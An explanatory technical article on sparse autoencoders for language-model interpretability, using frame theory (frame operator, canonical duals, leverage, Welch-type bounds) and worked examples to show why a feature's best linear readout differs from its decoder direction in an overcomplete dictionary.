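# Why the best linear readout of a feature differs from the feature's own direction in an overcomplete dictionary

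## What does it mean to read a feature out of an overcomplete dictionary?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. An SAE has two vectors for each feature. The encoder direction measures how strongly the feature is present in an input, and the decoder direction puts the feature back when the SAE rebuilds the activity. After training, the two vectors usually point in different directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) says that most earlier work took the decoder vector alone to be the feature. The paper instead treats a feature as a pair of vectors, one that reads from the network and one that writes into it.

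Reading is the harder job of the two, and the reason is that features overlap.

### Features as directions, and too many of them

Each layer of a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of m numbers. That list is a vector in m-dimensional space, and these vectors are the layer's activations. The individual numbers seem rarely to stand for just one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

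The usual solution is to look at directions instead of single numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a property such as "this text is in French" has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) warn that the hypothesis isn't trivial, and they consider three definitions of "feature" without committing to any. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) mention exceptions in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, such as quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that take up several dimensions. An SAE still assumes that activations are sums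 of feature directions, so we analyze its readouts under that assumption.

If a layer has m dimensions and more than m features, the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal to each other. To see why, take any set of nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors and suppose some weighted sum of them is zero. The inner product of that sum with any one of the vectors leaves only that vector's own term, so its weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and an m-dimensional space can contain at most m linearly independent vectors.

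The directions in an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be orthogonal, but their overlaps can be small. The number of almost orthogonal directions, with every overlap below some small tolerance, can grow exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues use the word superposition for a representation that holds more features than it has dimensions, and they showed that small networks can learn one. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and the other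 pairs overlap by −0.81. These overlaps are large, but the network can tolerate them because sparse features are seldom active at the same time and so rarely interfere with each other.

### The dictionary and the autoencoder

Put the p feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D with m rows. This matrix is the dictionary, and each column dᵢ, scaled to length one, is an atom. The dictionary is overcomplete when p is larger than m. An activation x then has the form

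x = Dz + ε = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₚdₚ + ε

where the list of coefficients z is the code and ε is noise, a catch-all for whatever the atoms do not account for. The set of atoms with nonzero coefficients on a given input is the support, A. In the sparse case A is a small part of the dictionary.

Somebody who studies a trained network sees only x. Even with D in hand, getting z back looks hopeless at first, since infinitely many codes produce the same x once p exceeds m. Sparsity rescues the problem by ruling out nearly all of them. Classical sparse coding takes the direct route and runs a separate optimisation for every input, looking for a code that is both sparse and accurate. An SAE replaces that search with one fixed formula. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, write the standard architecture in essentially this form:

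ẑ = σ(Wᵀx + b),  x̂ = Dẑ

Column wᵢ of the encoder matrix W is the readout for feature i. Its inner product with the activation gives a score, the bias bᵢ shifts that score, and the nonlinearity σ sets most scores to zero. The simplest choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Another is TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The resulting scores form the estimated code ẑ, and the decoder sums the atoms, weighted by the entries of ẑ, to produce the reconstruction x̂.

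Bricken and colleagues trained such SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. Each training run used about eight billion activation vectors. Training minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which pushes the code towards sparsity. They fixed the decoder columns at length one. Without a constraint like this, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms. They didn't constrain the length of the encoder columns, so a readout can differ from its atom in length as well as direction.

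This one-pass approach is called amortised inference. The search is done once, during training, and every later input needs only a quick formula, so the same wᵢ has to serve whatever else is active. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this approach for features that switch on and off independently in Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other atom, no single linear readout gives the correct probability that the feature is on for every input, whatever bias is added and whatever scalar function is applied afterwards. The "best readout" is therefore the best compromise over some range of inputs.

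The most important design choice here is whether to tie the weights, which forces each encoder direction to equal its decoder direction, or to let training move the two independently. Elhage and colleagues tied them in their toy model, partly to make clear which direction belongs to a feature and partly because the transpose of a matrix with orthonormal columns undoes it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also uses tied weights, to keep features as plain directions, although this may make reconstruction worse. Bricken and colleagues left the weights untied.

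### What one readout picks up

To see what is at stake in that choice, substitute the model for x into the score, leaving the bias aside for a moment:

wᵢᵀx = (wᵢᵀdᵢ)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢᵀdⱼ)zⱼ + wᵢᵀε

Shi and colleagues split a linear readout into three terms in the same way. The first is the readout's response to its own feature, which comes through at full size if wᵢᵀdᵢ = 1, a condition called unit response. The second is cross-talk, the response to every other active atom. The third is the noise along wᵢ.

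Reading with the atom itself is the obvious thing to try. Setting wᵢ = dᵢ gives

dᵢᵀx = zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢᵀdⱼ)zⱼ + dᵢᵀε

When each feature's readout is its own atom, its response to that atom is exactly one, because the atoms have unit length. The cross-talk between two features is the inner product of their atoms, so the readout for feature 1 responds to atom 2 as strongly as the readout for feature 2 responds to atom 1. Costa and Tolooshams note that wᵢᵀdⱼ need not equal wⱼᵀdᵢ once the readouts are free to differ from the atoms, and that two atoms can then overlap heavily while neither readout responds to the other's atom.

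Two atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), are enough to show how. Both have length one, and their overlap is 0.6, so they are about 53° apart. We can compare reading feature 1 with its own atom, d₁, to reading it with the vector (1, −0.75), ignoring noise for now.

| Code (z₁, z₂) | Activation x | Read with d₁ = (1, 0) | Read with (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
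| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 0 |

When only feature 2 is on, reading feature 1 with its own atom gives 0.6, though the correct value is 0. If feature 2 is on at strength 2, the reading rises to 1.2, which is higher than the reading when feature 1 alone is on at strength 1. The tilted readout gives the correct value in every row.

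The rest of the encoder can sometimes remove the cross-talk from reading a feature along its own atom, so the readout direction doesn't have to tilt away from the atom. Shi and colleagues analyze two on-off features stored in a single dimension as opposite directions, +1 and −1. The cross-talk there is negative, so a ReLU removes it, and the readout is wrong only when both features are on at once. The best purely linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. But a ReLU doesn't remove the cross-talk from the overlap of 0.6 in the table, because that overlap is positive.

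Another option is to add a negative bias to the readout. Elhage and colleagues found this important in their toy models, roughly because it lets a network discard small amounts of noise. In the example, a bias of −0.6 removes the false reading caused by feature 2 at strength 1. But it also lowers the correct reading of feature 1 from 1 to 0.4, and feature 2 at strength 2 still produces a false reading of 0.6, which is larger than the correct one. The bias is constant, while cross-talk varies with the input. Costa and Tolooshams's analysis of tied SAEs concludes that a bias can compensate for the average cross-talk but in general cannot cancel it for each input. Changing the readout direction can cancel it for each input, at least in this small example.

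The tilted readout (1, −0.75) equals 1.56 times d₁ minus 0.94 times d₂, so it measures along atom 1 and subtracts some of what is along atom 2. A commenter on *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a LessWrong post about two teams' SAEs, one tied and one untied, described untied weights in nearly these terms. Untying lets an SAE compute feature A's activation as the dot product along A minus the dot product along B, which could act as denoising when A and B never occur together but are not orthogonal. The commenter was countering a colleague's argument for tying, that a network's own layers probably extract a feature with a simple dot product. That argument seems weak as an objection to untied weights, because the subtraction is itself a simple dot product with a different vector.

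Bricken and colleagues report something like the two-atom picture in a real dictionary. Three of their features respond to different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). These features have similar decoder vectors. Their encoder vectors are also similar but point further apart, which Bricken and colleagues say prevents cross-talk between the features.

### What the tilt costs

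The cosine between (1, −0.75) and d₁ is 0.8, so a perfect readout for this dictionary is about 37° away from the atom. Its length is 1.25, because a vector at an angle to d₁ must be longer than d₁ to keep a dot product of 1 with it. If noise has the same variance in every direction, the variance it adds to the score is proportional to the squared length of the readout, so it is 1.56 times as large as with the atom. If there is a lot of noise and feature 2 rarely fires, the atom could be the better readout.

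The second drawback appears once the dictionary is overcomplete, with more atoms than dimensions. With only two atoms in the plane, the cancellation could be exact because a readout has two coordinates. Requiring a response of 1 to d₁ fixes one, and requiring a response of 0 to d₂ fixes the other. If we add a third atom, d₃ = (0, 1), there is no free coordinate left to cancel it. Using d₁ itself as the readout gives no response to d₃, but the tilted readout (1, −0.75) responds with −0.75. If we measure interference as the sum of squared responses to the other atoms, the total is 0.36 for d₁ and about 0.56 for the tilted readout. A milder tilt, (1, −0.3), has less interference than either. It responds to d₂ with 0.36 and to d₃ with −0.3, for a total of about 0.22.

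So some compromise works better than both the atom and the readout that cancels one neighbour completely, and it depends on all the other atoms. It can be found with frame theory, the branch of linear algebra that deals with overcomplete sets of vectors, using the frame operator (a matrix built from the whole dictionary) and the canonical dual (a companion set of vectors).

The answer affects how we should judge a trained SAE. We can call the gap between a feature's encoder and decoder directions encoder drift, and measure it by the cosine between them. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, he found a median cosine of only 0.5, and took this as a sign that the encoder was detecting each feature while avoiding interference from similar ones. He may be right, but poor training could also turn an encoder direction away from its decoder direction, and the cosine alone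 can't distinguish the two explanations. Distinguishing them requires knowing which readout is best for a given dictionary and how far it should lie from the decoder direction.

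## Which linear readout picks up the least interference?

In the dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the readout (1, −0.3) had less interference than either the first atom or the readout that cancels one neighbour completely. A little algebra finds the best readout for that atom. Unit response fixes the first coordinate at 1, so every candidate has the form (1, t). Its responses to the other two atoms are 0.6 + 0.8t and t, and the sum of their squares is

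0.36 + 0.96t + 1.64t²

This is smallest at t ≈ −0.29, so (1, −0.3) was very nearly the best.

A real dictionary may have thousands of atoms in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the best readout still means minimising a quadratic, but over hundreds of free coordinates. The quadratic depends on how all the atoms are spread through the space, which frame theory describes with a single matrix.

### Frames and their duals

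Duffin and Schaeffer introduced frames in 1952 as a generalisation of Fourier series. A frame is like an orthonormal basis, except that its vectors can overlap and can outnumber the dimensions. Frames therefore suit superposition, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study when a network can recover its features.

The atoms d₁, …, dₚ form a frame if there are two positive numbers α and β such that, for every vector x,

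α‖x‖² ≤ Σᵢ (dᵢᵀx)² ≤ β‖x‖²

The sum in the middle is the total squared response to x when each atom acts as a readout. The numbers α and β are frame bounds. A positive lower bound means that no nonzero x is orthogonal to every atom. *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications* (2015) proves that any finite set of vectors that spans a finite-dimensional space is a frame for it. So an SAE's dictionary is a frame unless its atoms fail to span the space. In that case, the decoder cannot write outside their span, and the analysis below still holds within it.

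The matrix that describes the spread of the atoms is the frame operator:

S = DDᵀ = d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + dₚdₚᵀ

For any x, the product xᵀSx equals the total squared response in the definition above. The eigenvectors of S are the directions that S stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The eigenvalue of a unit-length eigenvector e is eᵀSe, the sum of e's squared overlaps with all the atoms, so it is larger in directions where the atoms are more concentrated. With unit-length atoms, the m eigenvalues add up to p, so their average is p/m. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei (2011), in *A Short Course on Frame Theory*, prove that the tightest frame bounds are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. Since the smallest eigenvalue is positive, S has an inverse.

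The inverse gives a way to take any vector apart and put it back together. Writing x as SS⁻¹x and expanding S gives

x = Σᵢ (dᵢᵀS⁻¹x) dᵢ

The vectors S⁻¹dᵢ are the canonical dual of the dictionary. If we read x with them and sum the atoms weighted by the readings, we get x back exactly. This is an SAE without its bias and nonlinearity, with S⁻¹dᵢ as the encoder directions and dᵢ as the decoder directions.

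An overcomplete dictionary has infinitely many sets of readouts that can do this, called duals, and the canonical dual is only one of them. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei illustrate this with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). These differ in length, which a frame allows. They give two duals for these vectors, and inverting S gives the canonical one. The table shows how each represents the input (1, 0).

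| Readouts | Coefficients for x = (1, 0) | Sum of squared coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 6 |
| Canonical: (2/3, 1/3), (1/3, 2/3), (1/3, −1/3) | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |

All three sets of coefficients reconstruct the input, but the canonical ones have the smallest sum of squares. Duffin and Schaeffer proved this for every frame and every input. Let c = DᵀS⁻¹x be the canonical code and b any other code with Db = x. Then D(b − c) = 0, so b − c is orthogonal to every row of D. Since c is a weighted sum of those rows, b − c is also orthogonal to c. By Pythagoras, ‖b‖² = ‖c‖² + ‖b − c‖², which is at least ‖c‖².

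Coefficients can be small without being sparse. The input in the table is exactly the first vector, so an SAE should find the code (1, 0, 0), but the canonical dual spreads the input over all three vectors. Its minimum-norm property is therefore a poor reason to read features with it. We can find a better reason by asking which readout has the least interference.

### Minimising the interference

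For feature i, we want the vector w that minimises

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵀdⱼ)²  subject to  wᵀdᵢ = 1

The sum weights every other atom equally, which suits features that fire equally often and equally strongly. Features that fire at different rates would need different weights.

Without the constraint, the best w would be zero, which has no cross-talk but also reads nothing. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a less obvious example. They take three unit vectors at 120° to each other and shrink the readouts until they respond to their own atoms at only 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest cross-talk is then 1/20, which looks excellent, but it rises to 1/2 once each readout is scaled back up to unit response. When they ran a gradient optimiser without the constraint, it also lowered cross-talk by shrinking the readouts. Readouts should therefore be compared by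 their interference relative to their response to their own feature, a ratio that scaling doesn't change.

To solve the problem, add the missing term (wᵀdᵢ)² to the sum. The constraint makes that term equal to 1, so adding it doesn't change which w is best. The full sum is wᵀSw, and we can minimise it with a Lagrange multiplier μ:

L = wᵀSw − 2μ(wᵀdᵢ − 1)

Setting the gradient with respect to w to zero gives Sw = μdᵢ, so w = μS⁻¹dᵢ. The constraint then requires μ·dᵢᵀS⁻¹dᵢ = 1. The number dᵢᵀS⁻¹dᵢ is the leverage of atom i, written ℓᵢ, so μ = 1/ℓᵢ and the best readout is

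wᵢ = S⁻¹dᵢ / ℓᵢ

This is the rescaled dual: the canonical dual vector, divided by its leverage so that it has unit response. Substituting it into wᵀSw gives 1/ℓᵢ. Subtracting the 1 we added leaves an interference of

1/ℓᵢ − 1

Every other readout with unit response picks up more interference than wᵢ. Such a readout has the form wᵢ + v, where v is nonzero and orthogonal to dᵢ, and its interference is (wᵢ + v)ᵀS(wᵢ + v) = 1/ℓᵢ + 2vᵀSwᵢ + vᵀSv. Because Swᵢ = dᵢ/ℓᵢ, the cross term is a multiple of vᵀdᵢ, which is zero. The interference therefore exceeds the minimum by vᵀSv, which is positive. An error v of a given length adds the most interference when it lies along the crowded directions of S, where the eigenvalues are large.

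Borobia and colleagues state this result as a theorem but do not claim that the optimisation is new. Capon published the same calculation in 1969, with a covariance matrix in place of S. He used it for a beamformer, which combines the signals from an array of sensors. The beamformer keeps a signal from one chosen direction at full strength and lets in as little power as possible from everywhere else. ALISTA, an algorithm for sparse coding, also gets its readouts by solving this kind of problem.

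### What the leverage measures

The leverage is the canonical dual vector's response to its own atom. To see why it also determines the interference, collect the responses of all the canonical dual vectors to all the atoms in a p × p matrix, P = DᵀS⁻¹D. Its diagonal entries are the leverages. Multiplying P by itself gives P again, because the DDᵀ in the middle cancels one S⁻¹. *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) notes that the responses of any dual have this property, and that those of the canonical dual are also symmetric: readout i responds to atom j exactly as readout j responds to atom i. Comparing the diagonal entries of P² and P gives

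ℓᵢ = ℓᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ²

The last sum can't be negative, so a leverage can't exceed 1. It equals 1 only if the canonical readout has no cross-talk, which happens when no linear combination of the other atoms equals atom i. If the dictionary contains an exact copy of atom i, the copy adds another ℓᵢ² to the right-hand side, so the leverage is at most 1/2. Leverage measures how distinct an atom is from all the others together, not just from its nearest neighbour. The leverages sum to the trace of P, which is m, so their average is m/p.

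When p = m and the atoms are linearly independent, every leverage is 1 and no readout picks up interference. Even then, the readouts can be far from their atoms. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei give the example of atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, whose duals are (1, −1) and (0, √2). Each dual responds to its own atom with 1 and to the other with 0, but lies 45° from its own atom. In an overcomplete dictionary, the average leverage is below 1 and some interference is unavoidable. The total amount depends on how evenly the leverage is spread across the atoms.

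### When the atom is its own best readout

Reading feature i with its own atom satisfies the constraint and leaves an interference of dᵢᵀSdᵢ − 1. To compare it with the minimum, let S^½ be the symmetric positive matrix whose square is S, and let S^−½ be its inverse. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the vectors S^½dᵢ and S^−½dᵢ, gives

1 = (dᵢᵀdᵢ)² ≤ (dᵢᵀSdᵢ)(dᵢᵀS⁻¹dᵢ) = (dᵢᵀSdᵢ)ℓᵢ

Dividing by ℓᵢ and subtracting 1 shows that the atom's interference is at least 1/ℓᵢ − 1, as it must be. The useful part is the condition for equality. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality only when the two vectors are parallel, so S^½dᵢ = λS^−½dᵢ for some number λ. Multiplying both sides by S^½ gives

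Sdᵢ = λdᵢ

**The atom is its own best readout exactly when it is an eigenvector of the frame operator.** If its eigenvalue is λ, then S⁻¹dᵢ = dᵢ/λ and the leverage is 1/λ, so dividing S⁻¹dᵢ by the leverage gives dᵢ. Otherwise, the best readout points in a different direction and has strictly less interference than the atom.

Writing out Sdᵢ shows what this means for the other atoms:

Sdᵢ = dᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢᵀdⱼ)dⱼ

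The atom is an eigenvector when the sum on the right is parallel to dᵢ. This requires the parts of the neighbours perpendicular to dᵢ, each weighted by that neighbour's overlap with dᵢ, to cancel. If they don't, tilting the readout slightly against the remainder reduces the interference. Overlap therefore moves the best readout away from the atom when it is lopsided enough to leave a remainder, but overlap alone does not.

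In some dictionaries the overlaps balance for every atom at once. The simplest are tight frames, whose frame operator is a multiple of the identity. Every vector is an eigenvector of this operator, so every atom is its own best readout. For unit-length atoms the multiple is p/m, because the m equal eigenvalues add up to p. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei's example is the "Mercedes-Benz" frame, three unit vectors in the plane at 120° to each other. Its frame operator is 3/2 times the identity, so each leverage is 2/3 and each best readout has an interference of 1/2. Reading with the atom gives the same interference, because its overlap with each of the other two atoms is −1/2 and the squares add up to 1/2. Tilting the readout for (1, 0) to (1, t) brings it closer to orthogonal with one neighbour but further from orthogonal with the other, and raises the interference to 1/2 + 1.5t².

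Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the remaining interference by using the same three vectors to store the colours red, green and blue in two dimensions. A dark red with intensities (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with intensities (1, 2/3, 2/3) both become the vector (1/3, 0). The best linear readout for red gives 1/3 for both, which is correct for the dark red, but in the salmon the green and blue cancel two thirds of the red. No readout, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two colours, because their vectors are identical. If at most two of red, green and blue can be present at once, though, each vector corresponds to only one combination of intensities.

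A perfect match between atom and readout also doesn't show that a dictionary is good. Borobia and colleagues consider k copies of one orthonormal basis, placed side by side. This is a tight frame with S equal to k times the identity, so every atom is its own best readout. But each feature shares its direction with k − 1 others, so it is impossible to tell which of them is active.

### Tight frames in toy models

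Many of the arrangements that researchers have found in toy models of superposition also satisfy the eigenvector condition. The connection is through feature capacity, Shi and colleagues' term for a feature's squared overlap with itself divided by its total squared overlap with all features, including itself. For unit-length atoms, this is Cᵢ = 1/(dᵢᵀSdᵢ), so reading a feature with its own atom leaves an interference of 1/Cᵢ − 1, while the best readout leaves 1/ℓᵢ − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, a feature's capacity never exceeds its leverage, and the two are equal only when its atom is an eigenvector.

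The leverages sum to m, so the capacities sum to at most m. They reach m only if every atom is an eigenvector of S. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the atoms split into mutually orthogonal groups, and each group forms a tight frame for the subspace it spans. Shi and colleagues report the same structure for codes that reach the limit. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves a version of it for toy models: when capacity is used up, each feature lies within a single eigenspace of the frame operator.

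The opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons in toy models have capacities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 2/5. Each capacity equals the number of dimensions the shape occupies divided by its number of atoms, as a tight frame requires. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, for example, the squares of each atom's overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5, which is 1/Cᵢ − 1 for a capacity of 2/5. No linear readout can reduce the interference below this value.

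Elhage and colleagues tied their weights, so each feature's encoder could not drift from its atom. Even with untied weights, interference in a perfect pentagon would not have moved the best linear readout away from its atom. A test of whether interference causes drift therefore needs a dictionary whose atoms overlap unevenly.

### A dictionary where some readouts move

Three atoms in the plane are enough for this: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₃ = (0, 1). They are the atoms from the start of the section with the two coordinates swapped, listed in the opposite order. The frame operator and its inverse are

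S = [1.64, 0.48; 0.48, 1.36]  S⁻¹ = [0.68, −0.24; −0.24, 0.82]

with a semicolon between the rows. For atom 1, S⁻¹d₁ is the first column of the inverse, (0.68, −0.24). Its inner product with d₁ is 0.68, which is the leverage. Dividing by it gives the best readout, (1, −0.35). The same steps give the other two rows of the table.

| Atom | Leverage | Best readout | Cosine between them | Interference with the atom as readout | Interference with the best readout |
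|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 0) | 0.68 | (1, −0.35) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.50 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| d₃ = (0, 1) | 0.82 | (−0.29, 1) | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Atom 2 overlaps both of the other atoms, has the lowest leverage and receives the most interference, yet its best readout is exactly its own direction. Atom 3 overlaps only atom 2, but its best readout tilts 16° away from its own direction. In this dictionary, then, more overlap goes with less tilt.

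This is because d₁ and d₃ are orthogonal. Together they contribute the identity to the frame operator, so S is the identity plus d₂d₂ᵀ, and d₂ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Moving the readout for atom 2 sideways by t gives (0.8 − 0.6t, 0.6 + 0.8t). Its squared responses to d₁ and d₃ add up to 1 + t², so moving it in either direction increases the interference.

No other atom balances atom 1's overlap with atom 2. The other eigenvector of S is (0.6, −0.8), with eigenvalue 1, and d₁ is 0.8 times the crowded direction (0.8, 0.6) plus 0.6 times (0.6, −0.8). Applying S⁻¹ divides each part by its eigenvalue. The part along the crowded direction falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the other stays at 0.6, so the result tilts away from the crowded direction. In a larger dictionary, S⁻¹ divides by the eigenvalue along each of the m eigenvectors, which reduces an atom's components most in the directions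 where the other atoms are concentrated.

Tilting the readout by about 19° reduces atom 1's interference by roughly a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.47. The readout still responds to d₂ with 0.59 and now also responds to d₃ with −0.35. If noise is equal in every direction, the tilt also raises the noise variance in the reading by about 12%.

Suppose feature 2 in the same dictionary is on by itself at strength 1, giving the activation (0.8, 0.6). The canonical dual vectors read 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three features. Summing the atoms with those weights rebuilds the activation exactly, but the reading for feature 2 is only half its true value. Rescaling the duals changes the readings to 0.59, 1 and 0.37. Feature 2 is now correct, but the weighted sum of the atoms is (1.39, 0.97), far larger than the activation. A nonlinearity would have to remove the two false readings before the decoder could use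 these scores. Rescaling changes only the length of each readout, so the cosine between an SAE's encoder and decoder directions can't be used to determine which of the two lengths the SAE has learned.

Adding an atom to this dictionary can remove the tilt between each atom and its best readout. *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications* gives a way to make any frame in m dimensions tight by adding at most m − 1 vectors. Here it adds one, (0.6, −0.8). The four atoms now form two orthonormal bases, and S is twice the identity. Every atom is its own best readout, but the interference for atom 1 has risen from 0.47 to 1. The size of the tilt therefore doesn't measure how much interference there is in a feature's readout.

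The frame bounds do limit how large the gap can be. With α and β as the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S, a classical result called Kantorovich's inequality implies that the cosine between an atom and its best readout is at least

2√(αβ) / (α + β)

In the three-atom dictionary the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the cosine between an atom and its best readout cannot fall below 0.943. Atom 1 is very close to that limit. For a cosine as low as 0.5, the median in Nanda's replication, the largest eigenvalue must be at least 14 times the smallest. Anyone with the decoder matrix can compute that ratio. If it were below 14 for Nanda's dictionary, equally weighted interference could not fully explain his result.

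## How much interference remains after the best linear readout?

The best readouts for the three-atom dictionary left interferences of 0.47, 1.00 and 0.22. A different set of atoms might allow less interference, but the numbers of atoms and dimensions limit how much less.

### A floor set by two numbers

The responses of all the readouts to all the atoms form a p × p matrix, M = WᵀD. Its diagonal entries are each readout's response to its own atom, and its off-diagonal entries are cross-talk. If every readout had unit response to its own atom and no cross-talk, M would be the identity, whose p rows are linearly independent. But M is the product of a p × m matrix and an m × p matrix, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most m. When p is larger than m, M therefore can't be the identity, and readouts with unit response must have some cross-talk.

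The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, shows how much. Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the space that M's columns span. This space has at most m dimensions, so the squared entries of Q add up to at most m. Projecting M onto its own column space changes nothing, so QM = M and

tr M = tr(QM) = Σᵢⱼ QᵢⱼMᵢⱼ

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the square of this sum is at most m times the sum of the squared entries of M. With unit responses the trace is p, and the squared entries add up to p plus the total squared cross-talk. So p² ≤ m(p + total), which gives

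total squared cross-talk ≥ p(p − m)/m

The squared cross-talk, averaged over the p(p − 1) ordered pairs of features, is at least (p − m)/(m(p − 1)), so the largest single cross-talk is at least the square root of that. When p is much larger than m, this lower bound is about 1/√m.

Borobia and colleagues prove the bound for readouts and atoms that need not be related. It belongs to a family of results named after Welch, who in 1974 bounded the overlaps within a single set of vectors, the case where each atom is its own readout. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) extends these results to infinite families of vectors. Letting the readouts differ from the atoms allows more dictionaries to reach the bound but doesn't lower it.

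With the atoms as readouts, only tight frames reach the floor. With the best readouts, the total is the sum of 1/ℓᵢ − 1 over all atoms. Since the leverages must add up to m, that sum is smallest when they are all equal to m/p. A dictionary can have equal leverages without being tight. Take these four atoms in three dimensions:

(1, 0, 1)/√2, (0, 1, 1)/√2, (−1, 0, 1)/√2, (0, −1, 1)/√2

The four atoms share a third coordinate, which makes the frame operator larger in that direction (2) than in the other two (1). Each atom overlaps two others by 1/2, so reading with the atoms gives a total squared interference of 2. The leverages are all 3/4, and the best readouts reduce the total to 4/3, which is the floor. The best readout for the first atom is (4/3, 0, 2/3)/√2, which gives less weight to the shared coordinate. Its responses to the other atoms are 1/3, −1/3 and 1/3, compared with overlaps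 of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 for the atom itself.

### Unequal leverages

The three-atom dictionary doesn't reach its floor, which is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Reading with the atoms gives a total of 2.0, and the rescaled duals reduce it to 1.69. The remaining 0.19 belongs to the dictionary, and no change of readout can remove it. Borobia and colleagues show that this excess is exactly

Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − c)² / (c²ℓᵢ), where c = m/p is the average leverage

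In this dictionary, atom 2 has the lowest leverage and accounts for 0.125 of the excess. Atom 3 accounts for 0.065, and atom 1 for almost none. Because the leverage ℓᵢ is in the denominator, a few atoms with very low leverage can make up most of the sum.

Borobia and colleagues took 40 released decoder matrices, 24 from SAEs and 16 from the ordinary layers of a language model, and scaled every atom to length one. They then divided each dictionary's lowest possible total by the floor. This ratio is 1.13 for the three-atom dictionary. It ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018 for the released matrices, and from 1.0000 to 1.0005 for random dictionaries of the same shapes. Every trained dictionary was further from the floor than its random counterpart, so being close to the floor is not evidence that training arranged the atoms well.

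The excess could have come from SAE training. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used SAEs that EleutherAI had trained with the same recipe on a small language model and on a randomly initialised copy of it. The ratios for the random copy were 1.0038 to 1.0065 across ten layers, and each was below the ratio for the trained model at the same layer. This suggests that the uneven leverage reflects what the language model has learned, although the evidence comes from a single pair of models. Another problem is that dead latents, SAE features that never fire, have no effect on what the SAE computes, but their atoms still change the leverages of all the others.

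Even at the worst ratio, 1.20, the floor set by the numbers of atoms and dimensions makes up most of the unavoidable interference. For p atoms in m dimensions, the average interference per feature at this floor is p/m − 1. One of the dictionaries had 85.3 atoms per dimension, so its readouts have an average interference of at least 84, compared with a squared response of 1 to their own features. Making a dictionary wider raises the floor, even if the ratio to the floor hardly changes. These measurements use only the decoder matrices, so they do not show whether the SAEs' encoders come close to the best readouts.

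### Why a dual frame cannot have unit responses

The best encoder is not a dual frame of the decoder, because the readouts in a dual frame cannot all have unit response to their own atoms when the dictionary is overcomplete. If the readouts W are a dual of D, then DWᵀ is the m × m identity, which has trace m. WᵀD has the same trace, and its diagonal entries are the responses of the readouts to their own atoms, so those responses add up to m. Unit responses would add up to p, which is larger than m.

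For p atoms on m neurons, the average response of a dual to its own atoms is m/p. With 4,096 atoms on 512 neurons, as in the SAE that Bricken and colleagues analysed, the average would be 1/8. The canonical dual therefore has to be rescaled to read out features at full size. *Cross Frame Potential* gives a Welch-type bound for duals whose responses all equal m/p.

In the three-atom example, the activation rebuilt from the rescaled readings was far too large. The trace of DWᵀ gives the average size of this effect. With unit responses the trace is p, so the rebuilt activation is p/m times too large on average, which would be eight times in the SAE from Bricken and colleagues.

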